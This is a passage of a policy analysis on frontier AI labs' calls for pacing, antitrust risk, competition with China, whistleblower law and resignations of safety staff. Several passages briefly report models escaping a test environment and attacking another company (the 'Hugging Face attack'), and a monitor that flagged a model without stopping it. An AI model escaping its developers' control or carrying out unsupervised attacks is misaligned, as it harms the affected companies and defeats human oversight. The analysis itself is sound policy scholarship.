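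| Google DeepMind | Proposed reviews that would be voluntary at first | Hassabis's plan targets only frontier models | Would accept it later, if the reviews became mandatory |

All three support exemptions for smaller companies, which counts in their favor, but they give up little by doing so. A company with $20 million in revenue won't overtake Anthropic soon, and Google, Meta and OpenAI are far too big to be exempt from any of these laws.

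Support for pacing would be better evidence of the labs' motives if they were clearer about whom it would hurt. In his August post, Amodei said that Anthropic's preferred version would limit the very best models and leave the companies behind them free to catch up, which "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs." A month later he wrote that coordinated pacing would give those labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." Both statements can be true if the leading labs keep their places relative to one another while the rest catch up. But Anthropic would give up its lead only if the law left the followers free. If it slowed everyone equally, Karpf's suspicion would be justified. The October draft left out most of the ideas about pacing, so it doesn't resolve this.

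The power to block a release is the hardest test of a company's motives, and here the draft bill counts against Anthropic. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the bill not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. But its weak points would have helped Anthropic's competitors too, which regulatory capture doesn't predict. Court review would have protected every developer from the government, and letting evaluators certify themselves would have lowered compliance costs for everyone. These provisions suggest that Anthropic wanted to limit its own burden rather than impose one on others.

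Capture also doesn't easily explain who fights regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, and Meta is spending millions on elections to keep rules light. If strict rules protected large companies, these companies should have welcomed them. They presumably expected the rules to hurt them more than protect them. The wish to stop a race explains Anthropic's requests better than capture does, although ordinary self-interest seems to have shaped the details of its bill. OpenAI has reversed its position on licensing twice, and neither motive alone explains its behavior well.

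### Why the labs can't simply agree to slow down

In a stag hunt, the labs could in principle make a private agreement and hire inspectors, but American competition law may forbid it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits and harms to competition, but treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the justification. Felstead warns that a court could see a coordinated pause as a limit on output, since rival labs would be agreeing to hold back their products.

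He applies the law to a scheme designed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under it, a lab whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on that model. The failure is reported to the other labs, which pause their own work on similar models until someone has investigated the danger and made it safe to resume. The legal risk is small if each lab decides for itself whether to pause, greater if the labs sign separate contracts with a shared auditor, and greatest if they make a formal pact. A pause is most credible when it includes firm commitments, notification, verification and consequences for cheating, but those features also help to prove that an illegal agreement exists.

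Good intentions might not protect AI labs from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected the defence. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI labs because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mainly on outsiders, but a lab would still face years of litigation and the risk of triple damages.

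On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's September essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX), alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of their products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from competition law. Two days later Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption or for legislation, and the next day its policy chief confirmed that its joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew of the antitrust risk. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

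The request for an exemption also made officials more suspicious. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that companies asking for both regulations and an exemption were seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge," as Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. The administration later called the companies' bid "moat-digging," according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Critics of monopoly outside government agreed, and Hanley and Rao (2026) dismissed the request as a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

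There are milder options than an antitrust waiver. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked competition experts about safety agreements. Almost none wanted Congress to write a special exemption. The most common view was that guidance would help, such as letters in which the Justice Department says in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that the labs already have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. Congress could also protect one kind of cooperation at a time. Jordan Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, describes a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would let labs share information about threats.

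Felstead argues that a law requiring every lab to slow down would mostly remove the antitrust problem, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. This gives the labs a reason to want binding rules that is unrelated to keeping out start-ups. With an antitrust exemption, the companies would decide among themselves how much to slow down and who could join, whereas a law would leave those decisions to Congress or a regulator. Amodei asked for a waiver in September but emphasized legislation in November, which is therefore some evidence against the theory that the labs want a cartel.

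### China

An American law would not bind labs in China. Sacks says that testing and approval would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints." The whole American industry would then be in the position of the lab that paces alone in the two tables.

Kahn replies that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling data and identifying AI-generated content. This shows that China is willing to regulate AI, but such rules hardly slow the training of a frontier model. His better reply is that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material, so safety rules don't automatically make a country lose to a rival.

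How much of their lead American labs would lose under a US law depends on the rule and on the size of that lead. According to a discussion on the blog Strange Loop Canon, the blogger Scott Alexander has estimated that the safety rules being considered would add only 1–2% to a lab's work, or about four to seven days a year. A critic quoted there objects that evaluators slow down everyone around them, so the rules would add more than that.

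Suppose American labs are nine months ahead of Chinese labs and both otherwise advance at the same speed. A rule that delayed American labs by a week a year would take decades to erase that lead, while one that delayed them by three months a year would erase it in three years. The objection that regulation would let China catch up is therefore weak against testing and transparency rules, but strong against a prolonged slowdown by the United States alone.

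Supporters of pacing mostly accept this. Amodei wants safety talks with China while the United States keeps its limits on chip exports. Those limits also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so he has a commercial interest in them too. He has praised the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In comments collected by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Dean Ball of OpenAI says a deal could begin with just the two countries.

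The Trump administration's position has been harder to defend. It has argued that international AI governance would weaken the United States against China, The Next Web reports, though it may be softening that view. But an international agreement is the most direct way to bind China, so a government that rejects one can't fairly use China's freedom from rules as a decisive argument against rules at home. Waiting would also leave the United States less time to spend on safety, because Chinese open-weight models are shrinking its lead.

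## What stops employees from speaking out, and what has been done about it?

Lawmakers who want to know whether a lab's fears are genuine could learn a lot from its employees, who see unreleased models and hear the internal arguments about them. But most of these employees have signed contracts that limit what they can reveal, and much of their pay can depend on staying until a certain date.

### What an employee risks

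Confidentiality agreements are normal at technology companies. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), an open letter from 13 current and former lab employees, argues that the labs' agreements are too broad because they let staff raise concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues."

Unlike a confidentiality agreement, a non-disparagement agreement stops people from criticising an employer even if they use only public facts.

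Shares make leaving expensive. Suppose a lab promises a new engineer 4,800 shares worth $100 each. The shares vest, or become the engineer's property, in stages over four years with a one-year cliff. This means the engineer gets nothing until the end of month 12, then a quarter of the shares at once, and 100 more each month after that.

| Engineer leaves at the end of | Shares vested | Value kept | Value given up |
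| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Month 10 | 0 | $0 | $480,000 |
| Month 13 | 1,300 | $130,000 | $350,000 |

An engineer who becomes alarmed in month 10 and expects to lose their job for saying so gains $130,000 by staying quiet for three more months. After the vesting cliff, each month of silence is worth another $10,000.

Speaking out can also damage an employee's career. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a researcher with a reputation for causing trouble has few other places to work. In the San Francisco Bay Area, both spouses often work in AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, so one person's warning can put two jobs at risk. Employees on work visas could lose their right to stay in the country.

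Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has retaliated against an employee. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. She denies the accusation. Whoever is right, colleagues who saw this happen may have become more careful about objecting.

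Until recently, the law did little to protect employees who warned about dangerous but legal conduct by their employers. Sayidali and her co-authors explain that the United States has no general whistleblower law. The federal statute that protects warnings about a "substantial and specific danger" covers only government employees. Protections for private-sector workers mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most states, though not New York, protect only reports of lawbreaking. A researcher who thought a new model could help someone build a biological weapon might have had no legal violation to report.

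### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he no longer trusted its leaders to handle very powerful AI responsibly. OpenAI wanted him to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. He refused, at the risk of losing nearly $2 million in vested shares.

The public learned about these agreements on 17 May 2024, when Kelsey Piper of Vox described one she had seen. She reported that it barred former employees from ever criticising OpenAI or even admitting that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested shares.

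Ordinary vesting gives employees a reason to stay, but these terms gave OpenAI power over them after they left. Under such an agreement, the engineer who left in month 13 would have had to choose between keeping the $130,000 and keeping the right to criticise the company. An employee who left after four years would have had $480,000 at stake.

Altman responded the next day, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he hadn't known about the provision, according to Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his apology, which says this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed running openai." Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' shares. He may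 have signed them without reading closely, but they make his claim of ignorance harder to accept. It also matters little that OpenAI never used the provision, because the threat of losing shares can keep people quiet without being carried out.

On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested shares and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from their non-disparagement terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). *OpenAI Fallout*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raised the possibility that OpenAI had left out some prominent safety researchers, who would still be unable to say so. Piper was confident that the company had withdrawn the agreements widely.

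OpenAI reversed its policy within six days of the first story. Kokotajlo's private refusal had not changed the policy, and no court or regulator had intervened, so publicity was probably decisive.

Whistleblowers also complained that year to Gary Gensler, who then chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. According to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, they alleged that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, required employees to get approval before disclosing information to federal authorities, and made them give up any reward for whistleblowing. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements. The complaint was about OpenAI's contracts rather than its models, probably because SEC rules already forbid companies to obstruct whistleblowers,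 while no rule forbade most of the dangers that worried the whistleblowers.

### Four demands

*A Right to Warn* appeared on 4 June, twelve days after OpenAI's reversal. Eleven of its 13 signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI, and the other two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. The four still at OpenAI all signed anonymously. The only current lab employee who signed by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

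The letter asked the companies for four commitments. It did not ask Congress for a law, although it said employees had to hold the labs accountable only because the government wasn't doing so effectively.

| Demand | How far it has been met |
| --- | --- |
| No agreements against criticism about risks, and no retaliation through vested shares | Largely met at OpenAI; no promise that covers the whole industry |
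| A verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Partly met: SB 53 requires an anonymous internal channel at large developers, but no independent body |
| A culture of open criticism, including in public, that still protects trade secrets | Hard to judge from outside |
| No retaliation against people who share confidential information publicly after other routes have failed | Not met in American law; no lab appears to have promised it |

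The third demand is the hardest to assess. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, but that letter didn't criticise either of them. A better test would be how a lab treats an employee who publicly says that the lab's latest model is unsafe.

The fourth demand would be the hardest for a company to accept, because it would let individual employees decide when other routes have failed. As a compromise, the signatories proposed that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees would use it first and avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily.

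### What companies have good reason to keep secret

A lab has strong reasons to keep some things confidential. A published training method can save a competitor months of work. A description of how to get around a model's safeguards could help a criminal, and details of a lab's security could help a foreign government steal the model. Safety research also depends on people being frank. If engineers expect their half-formed worries to appear in a newspaper, they may stop writing them down, and the lab may miss a real problem.

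Critics of the labs accept much of this. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders distinguishes trade secrets, which would help another organisation copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions and safety measures that give no competitive advantage. He was a former OpenAI employee who signed the letter, and he objected to a system that left companies to judge the concerns employees raised about them. His distinction protects companies' inventions but does little to protect candid internal debate, since an internal argument may be the most revealing evidence of a safety problem.

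None of these reasons justifies OpenAI's exit agreements. A ban on all criticism covers opinions and public facts as well as secrets, and hiding the ban protects only the company's reputation.

Lawmakers have tried to protect company secrets mainly by limiting who receives a report, so that employees can tell officials about a danger without telling competitors. California also exempts these employee reports from public-records requests (LegiScan, *CA SB53*) and lets companies confidentially submit summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The proposed federal law would also protect people who report security weak enough to let someone steal advanced AI, which could help companies protect their own secrets.

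### Whom the laws protect

*A Right to Warn* objected that whistleblower law covered only illegal activity. That complaint has since shaped two pieces of American legislation, SB 53 and a federal bill called the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The EU instead added AI to a broad whistleblower directive from 2019.

| | SB 53 (California) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | EU directive |
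| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is protected? | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents; other employees when they report lawbreaking | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Employees, contractors and others, including relatives |
| For reporting what? | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of federal law involving AI, failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse | A breach of the AI Act or of other listed EU laws |
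| To whom? | The state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | A regulator, law enforcement, Congress, a manager, or a colleague with power to act | The company or the authorities, and the public as a last resort |

SB 53's strongest feature is its rule on proof. Under the text published by FindLaw, an employee who sues must show that reporting a danger probably contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same even without the report. This would matter in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's fired executive, where the two sides give different reasons for the dismissal. The law also requires large developers to send monthly updates to an employee who reports a danger internally, and to inform directors of such reports every quarter.

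California's AI whistleblower law has much narrower coverage than its supporters wanted. Late amendments removed contractors, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) argues that the changes weakened the safeguards. The law covers employees "responsible" for managing the risk of safety incidents, which the Institute for Law & AI says might include everyone who works on information security or only part of a safety team. Employees who aren't covered are still protected when they report that the company has broken the law, but not when they report a danger that breaks no law.

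A catastrophic risk must also involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The institute points out that a foreseeable risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial to one with $500 million in revenue. But an employee can also sue for damages and ask a court to stop the retaliation.

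The Hugging Face attack shows how much the threshold matters. Suppose an OpenAI employee had realised beforehand that the models might escape from their test and break into another company. SB 53 lists both escape from a developer's control and unsupervised cyberattacks, but the employee would have needed reason to expect a disaster on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The actual damage was far smaller. The federal bill sets no minimum number of deaths, so it would have been more likely to protect the employee.

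Even then, OpenAI might have defended itself by saying that it had responded to the danger by putting the models in a sealed environment. The U.S. Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would protect reports of a failure to "appropriately respond" to a danger. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for AIWI, support the bill overall but want Congress to delete "appropriately respond", because an employer could use almost any response as a defence.

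Under the bill, an employee who wins a case would get their job back and double their lost pay. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into private arbitration first. But courts haven't settled whether such remedies cover unvested shares. If the lab in the earlier example fired its engineer in month 10 for reporting a danger, the engineer might get double the lost salary but still lose the $480,000 grant. Gitau and colleagues also find that the bill doesn't protect an employee's visa status, or researchers at outside organisations that test a lab's models. The second gap matters because the rules that Amodei and other lab leaders now propose depend heavily on outside evaluators.

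The federal bill has made little progress. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Twenty-two groups later wrote to the chairman of the responsible Senate committee to support it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists the bill as still in committee, with no hearings or other activity. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and her co-authors considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote.

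In the EU, the AI Act extended the whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act from August 2026. The EU's AI Office opened an online channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. A danger that breaks no EU law still isn't covered, but the AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring one could be a breach. The directive also protects people who go public when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent, which neither SB 53 nor the American bill does. But it's doubtful how much these rules could help an engineer in San Francisco fired by an American employer.

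### Should Congress trade state laws for federal protection?

On 2 December 2025, ten organisations and seven individuals, including Kokotajlo, urged congressional leaders not to override state AI laws. Their letter, Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), argued that state safety standards define what employees can report, so overriding them would leave fewer violations to disclose and make state protections for people who report violations "hollow." The letter also warned that employees would lose SB 53's protection for reporting catastrophic risks even when no law has been broken.

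Later that month, President Trump issued an order against state AI laws after lobbying by companies including OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026).

The coalition supported the federal bill but opposed trading it for pre-emption of state AI laws, because it thought whistleblower protection would be worth much less without AI laws to enforce. That argument is weaker for the federal bill than for state law, because the bill doesn't protect reports of state-law violations anyway, and it would still protect warnings about dangers after pre-emption. But the coalition was right that employees could lose existing rights. For example, the federal bill has no equivalent protection for an employee who reports that a lab has broken SB 53.

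A deal that traded whistleblower protections for pre-emption of certain state laws was a realistic possibility. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act that combined the two (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*). By December, that risk had receded, because none of the three leading federal proposals would have overridden stronger state laws.

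### Have employees used the new channels?

The number of people who have used SB 53's protections is not yet public. California's attorney general must publish anonymous totals every year, and the first report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

Even that report will be incomplete, because it will count reports from covered employees that the attorney general has reviewed and leave out concerns that employees raised only inside their companies. Few companies may also have had to open an internal channel at first. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could publicly identify only OpenAI as large enough for SB 53 to require one, although Anthropic was already preparing to comply.

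A low number would also be hard to interpret. It could mean that the labs were handling problems well, that few employees were covered, or that people didn't trust the process. The institute warns that companies can probably work out who sent an anonymous report, especially if only a small group may use the channel, and that the law doesn't explicitly forbid them from trying.

The best-known disclosures have reached the public through the press. Vox exposed OpenAI's exit agreements, and Reuters obtained internal Meta guidelines that allowed chatbots to have "romantic" conversations with children. Jacob Coxon addressed the public directly when he resigned from Anthropic. American law still gives the least protection to employees who go public.

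## What do resignations and public warnings change?

Employees who resign before speaking out can no longer be fired for it, but they are still bound by confidentiality agreements and lose their unvested shares. Besides Daniel Kokotajlo, at least six prominent people have left frontier AI companies since 2023 over safety or amid disputes about it. Lichtenberg compared most of these departures and found that the warnings were similar but had very different audiences.

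| Who left, and when | Role | Public claim | Reach | What their company did next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geoffrey Hinton, May 2023 | Pioneer of neural networks, at Google | General AI might arrive far sooner than he had thought, and could be catastrophic | News coverage worldwide | Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, signed the statement on extinction risk that month |
| Ilya Sutskever, May 2024 | Co-founder and chief scientist of OpenAI | He made no public accusation | News coverage, much of it about boardroom politics | OpenAI broke up the safety team he led with Jan Leike |
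| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Co-leader of OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million views | OpenAI opposed SB 1047 three months later |
| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Member of Anthropic's safeguards team | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million views in 48 hours | Anthropic loosened its promise to pause training that same month |
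| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Researcher who trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic | Both companies were "gambling with our lives" | Over 100 million views within days | Amodei said he mostly agreed, and called for a slowdown |
| David Robinson, by October 2026 | Leader of transparency work on OpenAI's safety team | Trial and error had become too dangerous | An essay in The Atlantic and an interview with Ezra Klein | OpenAI said it kept strengthening its safety practices |

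The last column gives the order of events, which doesn't establish cause. Hinton's departure probably helped make human extinction from AI a respectable subject in 2023, but the open letter calling for a six-month pause had appeared five weeks earlier.

OpenAI's behaviour in 2024 shows how little a famous resignation can do for regulation. The company lost its chief scientist and Jan Leike, the co-leader of its main long-term safety team, in one week, and by August it was arguing against California's bill. It withdrew its harsh exit agreements within days of the Vox report that May, but that complaint was about one document that OpenAI could easily cancel, whereas Leike was asking it to change its priorities.

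### Robinson's case against trial and error

Robinson's warning was the most detailed of the six. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He had also led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework, which sets how dangerous a model may be before OpenAI must add safeguards.

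Robinson objected to "iterative deployment," which Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) describes as OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems emerge. A company that works this way expects occasional failures. These are tolerable while they are small, but Robinson argued that they grow along with the systems. He wanted labs to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, where several layers of protection keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

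The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) gives some of Robinson's examples in *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tightened its controls, but they soon failed again. A monitoring system raised an alarm but did not shut the model down, and someone stopped the training run by hand two and a half hours later. Robinson also wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft in the air or reactors from melting down.

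Robinson proposed that labs borrow methods from those industries and learn how to make models behave safely when nobody is watching before building much stronger ones. He didn't think OpenAI would do this unprompted. He thought staff were too busy rushing from one launch to the next to consider big changes, so the pressure would have to come from outside. J. Nathan Matias (2026) called Robinson one of the most pragmatic people he knows and wrote that the day Robinson decides a problem is "too endemic to solve from the inside" is a day to take action.

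That is a reasonable inference, because Robinson had tried to work from the inside for years and was still recruiting an editor for OpenAI's safety reports on 10 September, less than a month before his essay. But he is better placed to judge whether OpenAI was careful than whether a law would make it more careful.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon was much less senior. He was 27 and had spent about three years on pretraining, mostly at OpenAI. On 8 September 2026 he announced in seven posts on X that he had left Anthropic after four months.

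He said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes," while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. He also said that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and "express fear privately," according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. He thought the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

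His posts offered a forecast and an account of what his colleagues believe. He revealed no secret document or hidden accident, so he is a whistleblower only in the loose sense. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. He worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners, and that fear of OpenAI and of China sometimes became an excuse for pressing on.

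Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so he probably gave up a great deal of money, though he hasn't said how much. He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." Leaving before his shares vested is a good answer to the suspicion that lab employees exaggerate AI's power to raise the share price, but not a complete one, because he still owns shares in OpenAI. However, he has called OpenAI irresponsible, which is unlikely to raise the value of those shares.

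Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that evening, about 83 minutes after Coxon's first post, based on the times encoded in their X post IDs. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

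His colleague Samuel Marks, posting in a personal capacity, also said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Julie Steele, on OpenAI's safety team, wrote that the industry needed to slow down.

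Hubinger is an excellent witness to what Anthropic's researchers believe and to whether the company has a plan. His admission that it doesn't have one came weeks before its shares went on sale and was awkward for the company, although Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that some people took it for calculated "fear marketing." His 10% figure deserves less trust because it is a personal estimate that nobody can check against past cases. It does match a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, cited by Nolan, in which the typical respondent gave a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad from losing control of advanced AI.

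Others rejected the warning. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic way for AI to kill everyone, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called the reaction a "doom loop" and said the free market and cooperation with government could reduce the harms.

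### What politicians did with it

Within about two days, Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell." Left-wing Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. Representative Lori Trahan pointed to the FRONTIER Act. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing models that are out of control.

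David Sacks, an adviser who opposes most AI regulation, said that Anthropic's share sale must wait until someone had investigated the whistleblower's claims. He would have had little reason to publicize the warning if he expected it to help Anthropic, but he could use it to embarrass the company.

Most of these people used the resignation to promote something they already wanted. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) points out that Sanders had been working on his bill beforehand. This fits John Kingdon's account of focusing events. Cruz's reaction is more informative because he chaired the Senate Commerce Committee and had long favoured light regulation of AI, but being frightened by a post doesn't mean he would support a bill.

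Coxon then became a campaigner. On 5 October he testified to the New York City Council alongside others who had recently left Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Associated Press's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that he compared the labs to start-ups that "move fast, break things, fix them later," an approach that works for a photo-sharing app. He thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control" on the current path. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also testified and stressed their focus on safety.

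A city council has little power over how a lab trains its models. President Trump has much more, but he dismissed fears of AI as a "hoax." Three weeks after Coxon's posts, the most widely read warning of the year, he signed the voluntary accord that left the companies to police themselves. Several bills also followed the posts, but they are unfinished, and no federal law has passed.

### Did Coxon prompt Amodei's essay?

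Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned. The blogger Rod Trent wrote in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that "the timing was not subtle" (Trent, 2026). On 13 September, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" (quoted by paddo).

In the essay, Amodei instead attributes his view to automated AI research and the attack on Hugging Face, and writes that he came to it over several months. An executive might not want to credit a former employee who had just denounced his company, so the omission doesn't rule out that the former employee influenced him.

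Other evidence supports his account better. OpenAI says its talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind began before Coxon left. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI favoured both a voluntary slowdown and binding rules in an essay two days before the resignation. Amodei also promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which would be a large decision to make from scratch in four days.

So the resignation almost certainly didn't give Amodei his main ideas, but it may have affected when he published them. Anthropic suddenly had a huge audience that wanted to know what its chief executive thought, and an essay that might have waited another week was more useful immediately. The surviving evidence can't settle whether the resignation affected the timing, though a dated draft would help.

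Amodei and Coxon also wanted different things. Coxon suggested a temporary ban on improving models, whereas Amodei's pacing would let training continue. Coxon thought nobody should start the final push to superintelligence "from a private company's Slack," but Anthropic continued to set its own pace. paddo concludes that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing." "Changed nothing" is too harsh, because Amodei's essay did commit Anthropic to letting outsiders watch its training. But Amodei probably had this in mind already, so it's hard to credit Coxon with it.

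In one documented case, Coxon's resignation led another insider to speak publicly sooner but didn't change his opinions. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier to join METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he says that he had planned to eventually write about his decision to leave, and that Coxon's resignation made him want to say more now. He asks for stricter reporting of accidents and near misses, disclosure of how fast AI is improving itself, and minimum standards for companies' safety plans.

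### Why so many people saw it

By 13 September paddo counted 169 million views of Coxon's first post, about 28 times as many as Leike's and 169 times as many as Sharma's. (X counts views rather than people, so one person can account for several.)

One explanation is that the public was already worried when Coxon resigned. Hinton warned people who were still amazed by ChatGPT, while Coxon addressed a country that had spent months arguing about data centres and electricity bills. This account, which Lichtenberg favours, may explain much of the difference between 2023 and 2026. It is less convincing for Sharma, who left the same company only seven months before Coxon. Opposition to data centres grew over those months, but not a hundredfold, and it had little to do with extinction. More relevant events also happened between the two resignations, including the break-ins in July and the letter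 that more than a thousand lab employees signed.

paddo thinks that confirmation by colleagues made the difference. Leike and Sharma had met silence from inside their companies, whereas "this time the building answered." Axios likewise says that the warning became "vastly more explosive" once Hubinger backed it. His reply came early enough to have influenced nearly all of the spread. However, a post that was already travelling fast would also have attracted more replies from colleagues, so the causation could run both ways.

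Some accounts overstate how many current lab employees confirmed Coxon's claims in reply. They count Benton, who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" but no longer worked at Anthropic. paddo also lists Pachocki, whose call for "extreme caution" came from the essay he published before Coxon posted anything. That leaves Hubinger, Marks and a few people at OpenAI, whose replies still made it hard to dismiss Coxon as one disgruntled employee.

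According to paddo, Zvi Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade, in which people reveal hidden opinions once others do. That describes Coxon's executives who are afraid in private. It fits Hubinger less well, because he had worked on these dangers for almost a decade and his chief executive had signed a public statement on extinction in 2023. Hubinger's blunt tone and his number were new to most readers, but people who knew him were probably already familiar with his opinion.

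The messages also differed more than the comparison suggests. Leike complained about priorities at one company, and "the world is in peril" could refer to almost anything. Coxon wrote that the people building AI think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, which needs no explanation. He also had help with publicity. The Wall Street Journal ran an exclusive interview 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that specialise in AI policy shared it within 15 minutes. Such planning is normal for someone with a message, but it gave Coxon an early advantage.

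### Why a cascade isn't evidence

Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described how alarm can reinforce itself in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People judge how likely something is partly by how easily an example comes to mind. A striking story makes a danger seem more probable, so people talk about it more, which makes it even easier to recall. Some people join in because they take others' concern as evidence, and others because agreeing earns approval or voicing doubt would make them look callous.

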